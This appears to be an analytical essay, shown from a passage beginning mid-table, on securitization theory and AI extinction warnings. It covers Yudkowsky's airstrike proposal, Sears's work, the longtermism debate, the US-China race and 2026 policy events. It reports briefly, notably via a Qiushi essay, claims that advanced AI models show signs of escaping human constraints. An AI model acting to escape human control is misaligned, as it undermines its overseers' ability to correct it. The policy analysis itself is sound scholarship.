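| Threatened object | Whatever has to survive | Everyone on Earth |
| Threat | The danger to its survival | Superintelligence, whoever builds it |
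| Extraordinary measure | Something the normal rules forbid | Airstrikes on data centers in countries outside the ban |
| Audience | The people whose agreement the measure needs | Governments and their voters |

No government has adopted his policy. In the theory's terms, Yudkowsky made a "securitizing move" but did not securitize superintelligence.

Securitization theory explains how people win permission for extreme measures, not whether the danger is real. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that securitizing an issue means only that someone has persuasively presented it as a threat to survival. Showing that Yudkowsky uses the language of survival therefore does not refute him. Scholars on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva also complain, among other things, that the theory remains underdeveloped and treats rhetoric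 and security as if they were apolitical.

### Why threats to all humanity rarely unite governments

Nathan Sears, a scholar of international relations, asked why states so rarely take extraordinary action to protect humanity as a whole. According to summaries of his work reprinted in the tribute *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he argued that no world body can speak and act for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers. They hear two competing accounts of the same technology, one that it threatens everyone and another that the threat is a rival who has it. If the second account prevails, each government fears its rival more than the shared danger and puts its own power first.

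Sears thought that which account prevails depends on how stable the balance of power is, how much influence each account's supporters have at home, and what leaders believe. In his dissertation, he applied this to the attempt to control atomic energy in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and AI since 2014.

*Against Aschenbrenner* lists ten cases that Sears examined and counts four as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons. The other six are international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the climate emergency, biodiversity loss, and AI. This record is less bleak than Sears's emphasis on failure suggests, especially since two of the failures concern the climate and the outcome for AI is still open. Sears also counted an attempt as a failure if states did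 not do enough to make humanity secure, which makes failures easy to find because few global dangers ever go away.

Some cases are also hard to classify. The Biological Weapons Convention banned a whole class of weapons, but it had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The clearest success, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, looked much like ordinary regulation. Its members restricted trade with countries outside the treaty and did not need to threaten military force.

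Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, believe every attempt to unite the world against nuclear weapons or climate change has failed so far, and they find existing explanations unconvincing. They look instead at how people think about time, because accepting a warning about such a threat means accepting that human history might end.

### What studies of AI have found

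Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and The New York Times. They labelled passages with 30 codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", then counted how often each code appeared and noted which codes appeared together. They looked for two ways of treating AI as a security issue. Threat-based language identifies an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures, including secrecy. Risk-based language describes conditions that might lead to harm and calls for precautions.

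US government documents on AI have differed in how much they emphasize regulation and militarization. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.3% of the codes, or labels assigned to passages, and "militarization" made up 1.6%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, regulation made up 3.3% and militarization 10.7%. That report mentioned China 696 times. Scientists and technical organisations mostly wrote about AI as a danger to humanity.

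In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States must reach superintelligence before China. *Against Aschenbrenner* counts 31 uses of "national security" in the essay and six of "humanity".

The study shows that American institutions describe the same technology in very different ways. It can't show that the language changed policy, because it measures what speakers said, not whether an audience agreed. A national security commission would also be expected to write about adversaries.

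*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews academic and policy writing and concludes that securitization, the treatment of AI as a security matter, largely drives the comparison with the Cold War. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that the military push for AI leaves life-or-death decisions to technologists instead of legislatures, and that weak military safety standards can spread to civilian systems. If so, securitization could make AI less safe.

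### Whether existential-risk thinking licenses atrocity

The harshest critic of the argument from extinction is the philosopher Émile Torres, who once worked within longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority. In 2021 essays attacking longtermism in Current Affairs and Aeon, Torres argued that counting trillions of possible descendants makes people fanatical about tiny risks, and that a powerful person who reasoned this way might commit atrocities with a clear conscience, as earlier believers in a coming utopia did.

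Torres points to a 2002 paper in which Bostrom wrote that a powerful state or coalition might have to act against other countries pre-emptively and without their consent. Torres also cites an example from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in which an American president learns that somebody in Germany, whom nobody can identify, has a one-in-a-million chance of building a weapon that would end humanity. If the president counts all possible future people, he could calculate that destroying Germany with nuclear weapons is the better choice.

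The people Torres criticises reject this conclusion. Häggström told the story to show why he would be very uneasy if politicians took such calculations literally. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord warns readers not to act alone or think that high stakes allow them to do whatever it takes. William MacAskill, another leading longtermist, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that people should not violate rights for the sake of a better long-term future.

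These replies show that the writers don't want atrocities, but Torres worries mainly about what their readers might do. A frightened president could accept Ord's estimate of the danger and ignore his advice. But rejecting longtermism would not remove the case for force. Yudkowsky argues mainly from the predicted deaths of people alive today, and anyone who shared his forecast would have reason to consider extreme measures even if they gave no weight to the distant future.

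No government has yet committed an atrocity to prevent AI from causing extinction, so Torres has to argue from analogy. Warnings meant for governments can also reach people with no authority to act on them, and the violence so far has come from private individuals. After the attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man who, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, had written online about existential risk from AI.

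Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, respond to Sears, who wanted security policy to protect humankind instead of the nation. They object that somebody has to decide what humanity needs and when there is an emergency, and that powerful states could pass off their own interests as everyone's. This objection doesn't depend on claims about future people. Governments have often justified wars as protecting human life.

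Hobson and Corry also worry about the move from threats to risks. A threat is specific and close, whereas a risk is only a condition that might lead to harm, so a government that polices risks may always find more to police. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, by contrast, recommend the language of risk because they expect it to lead to ordinary regulation. Which of them is right probably depends on who manages the risk. A police force that watched everyone who might one day train a dangerous model could easily become oppressive, but an agency that tested AI models as other agencies test medicines would be unlikely to.

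### The race with China

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, is more worried about claims that the United States and China are racing for a decisive strategic advantage. In a 2025 paper he called this story "The Most Dangerous Fiction", partly because it could come true if enough people believed it. A government that thinks its rival is racing will race too, and the rival then has to respond.

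He and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was imminent. The country's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, they wrote, and the government was concentrating on getting businesses to use AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project, whereas a commission that advises the US Congress had recommended an American one in 2024.

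Belief in an AI race between countries can make extreme measures look necessary. If the winner takes everything, coming second threatens the nation's survival. Any rule that slows American companies then helps China, and negotiating looks naive because a rival seeking dominance would cheat. If the United States seems to be losing anyway, sabotage and airstrikes may appear to be the only options left.

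American companies have mostly used the argument for more ordinary purposes. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke report that companies cite the AI race when they ask for new energy infrastructure, access to copyrighted data and an end to state regulation. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* finds the same message in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. It names Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote the paper that introduced MAIM, as a longtime promoter of the idea.

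These arguments do not always persuade their audience. According to Lawfare, lobbyists invoked China to support a federal moratorium on state AI laws. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium from a budget bill. *The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom*, another EA Forum essay, argues that Washington has securitized a general technology race, not a struggle for survival. Officials still weigh other concerns and disagree over how far export controls should serve purely economic ends.

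The argument has had the most effect on export controls. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, traces them partly to AI safety researchers, who had suggested restricting computing power to stop anyone from misusing AI. He argues that by late 2022 this had become a way to hold back China in particular. That October, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to Chinese companies. His account fits Sears's theory well, since a danger from AI in general turned into a danger from one country. But it is one-sided, because it gives little weight to the military uses of AI that Washington cited as its reason.

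"Fiction" is also a strong word, since Chinese companies are competing hard and their government could change its priorities. But the claim that Beijing is already sprinting towards superintelligence is doubtful, and Rendall and colleagues still saw no such sprint in October 2026. They quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Lawfare objects that AI competition has no finish line and that rivals quickly copy each other's advances. That has been true so far, though an intelligence explosion could create something like a finish line.

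### The dilemma for people who warn governments

Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could strengthen either argument. Clark saw a dilemma in RAND's study, because a warning may provoke an attack but silence would leave leaders unprepared. He suggests that future conflict over AI will probably depend on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", slang for believing that AGI will transform the world.

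Sears's work suggests that it also matters whether leaders see the threat as AI itself, which favours talks with China, or as China, which favours an attack. Advisers can stress the danger from AI, but they can't stop a president from seeing China as the threat, because any AI powerful enough to escape human control would also be a tempting weapon.

The people giving the warnings have their own interests. Clark's company, Anthropic, sells the technology he warns about. Triolo notes that its chief executive, Amodei, warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could lead to safety catastrophes, but by 2025 firmly supported winning it. Amodei has since called for a slower pace. An official who heard all three messages could reasonably wonder which one to act on.

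### Three events from 2026

Three events from 2026 are a rough test of these ideas, and none clearly shows a government using coercion because it feared human extinction.

| Event | Danger invoked | Done or only said | Was extinction the ground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese reactions to the CNAS report, September | An American attack on civilian data centers | Only said | No |
| US export controls on two Anthropic models, June | National security, the usual basis for such controls | Done, then reversed within three weeks | The law did not require it |
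| *Qiushi* essay, November | AI escaping control and threatening human survival | Only said | Yes, for the warning |

The CNAS report, which proposed that Washington consider strikes on Chinese data centers, was about the possibility that China would get AGI first. The news site 观察者网 repeated a charge of recklessness from the American arms analyst William Hartung, who had warned of a war between two nuclear powers. The site acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but said that discussing such strikes openly was poisonous in itself. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, told Kankan News that Americans were starting to treat AGI like a nuclear weapon, when it was closer to the internet, a foundation for almost every other technology. Peng was trying to return AI to normal politics. Neither the site's comments nor Peng's were official statements,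 and neither called for retaliation.

The export controls went further when, on June 12, the US Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells had cited a 2019 forecast, which proved correct, that states would restrict AI developers in this way on national security grounds, though in this case the developer was American.

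Export-control law covers national security and foreign policy, so officials did not have to claim that humanity was in danger. Outsiders cannot easily judge how officials make such decisions. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing AI models. Such secrecy is typical of the threat-based approach, even when the measure is fairly mild.

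The essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, comes closest to the warning that Sears hoped great powers would heed. According to the essay, the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and new safety standards, which are ordinary regulation. The essay weakens the claim that Chinese leaders would never take the danger seriously, but it does not establish a consensus between Beijing and Washington, and a government could also use such a warning to tighten its control at home.

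### The cost of not naming an emergency

Some warnings are right, even though a critic could use securitization theory to dismiss every one as a bid for power. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article that builds on Sears's work, argues that the world recognised the danger of nuclear weapons too late. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, by the same author, explains that when the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity. Many leading scientists wanted international control. President Truman was only half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people accepted the danger, countries had organised their defence around the bomb and could no longer easily give it up.

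The article suggests that the same could happen with AI. Governments also tend to put off dangers that are unlikely in any one year. For example, a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe gives a president with four years in office little reason to act, but the chance over a century is about 63%. The bomb is an imperfect example of the harm silence can do, though, because Truman and Stalin had both heard the warnings, and louder ones might not have changed Stalin's mind.

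Ignoring a danger to humanity can also defeat the purpose of national security. Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that, in a nuclear rivalry, a state that prepares only to survive its rivals may perish with them. Conversely, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that a government acting in its own interest can protect everyone. The United States gave up its biological weapons partly to keep them from spreading to its adversaries, which lowered the risk for the whole world. A state that feared AI-designed pathogens might similarly require companies that sell DNA to screen their orders, which would help its neighbours too.

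Warning of extinction doesn't commit anyone to extreme measures. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells class it as threat-based, but it named no enemy and proposed no measure. Governments prepare for pandemics mostly through laboratories, vaccines and health budgets. Many were unprepared for the pandemic in 2020 and ordered people to stay at home. An early warning about AI could likewise give governments time for testing, inspections and negotiation, whereas leaders who were warned late might have to choose between an airstrike and doing nothing.
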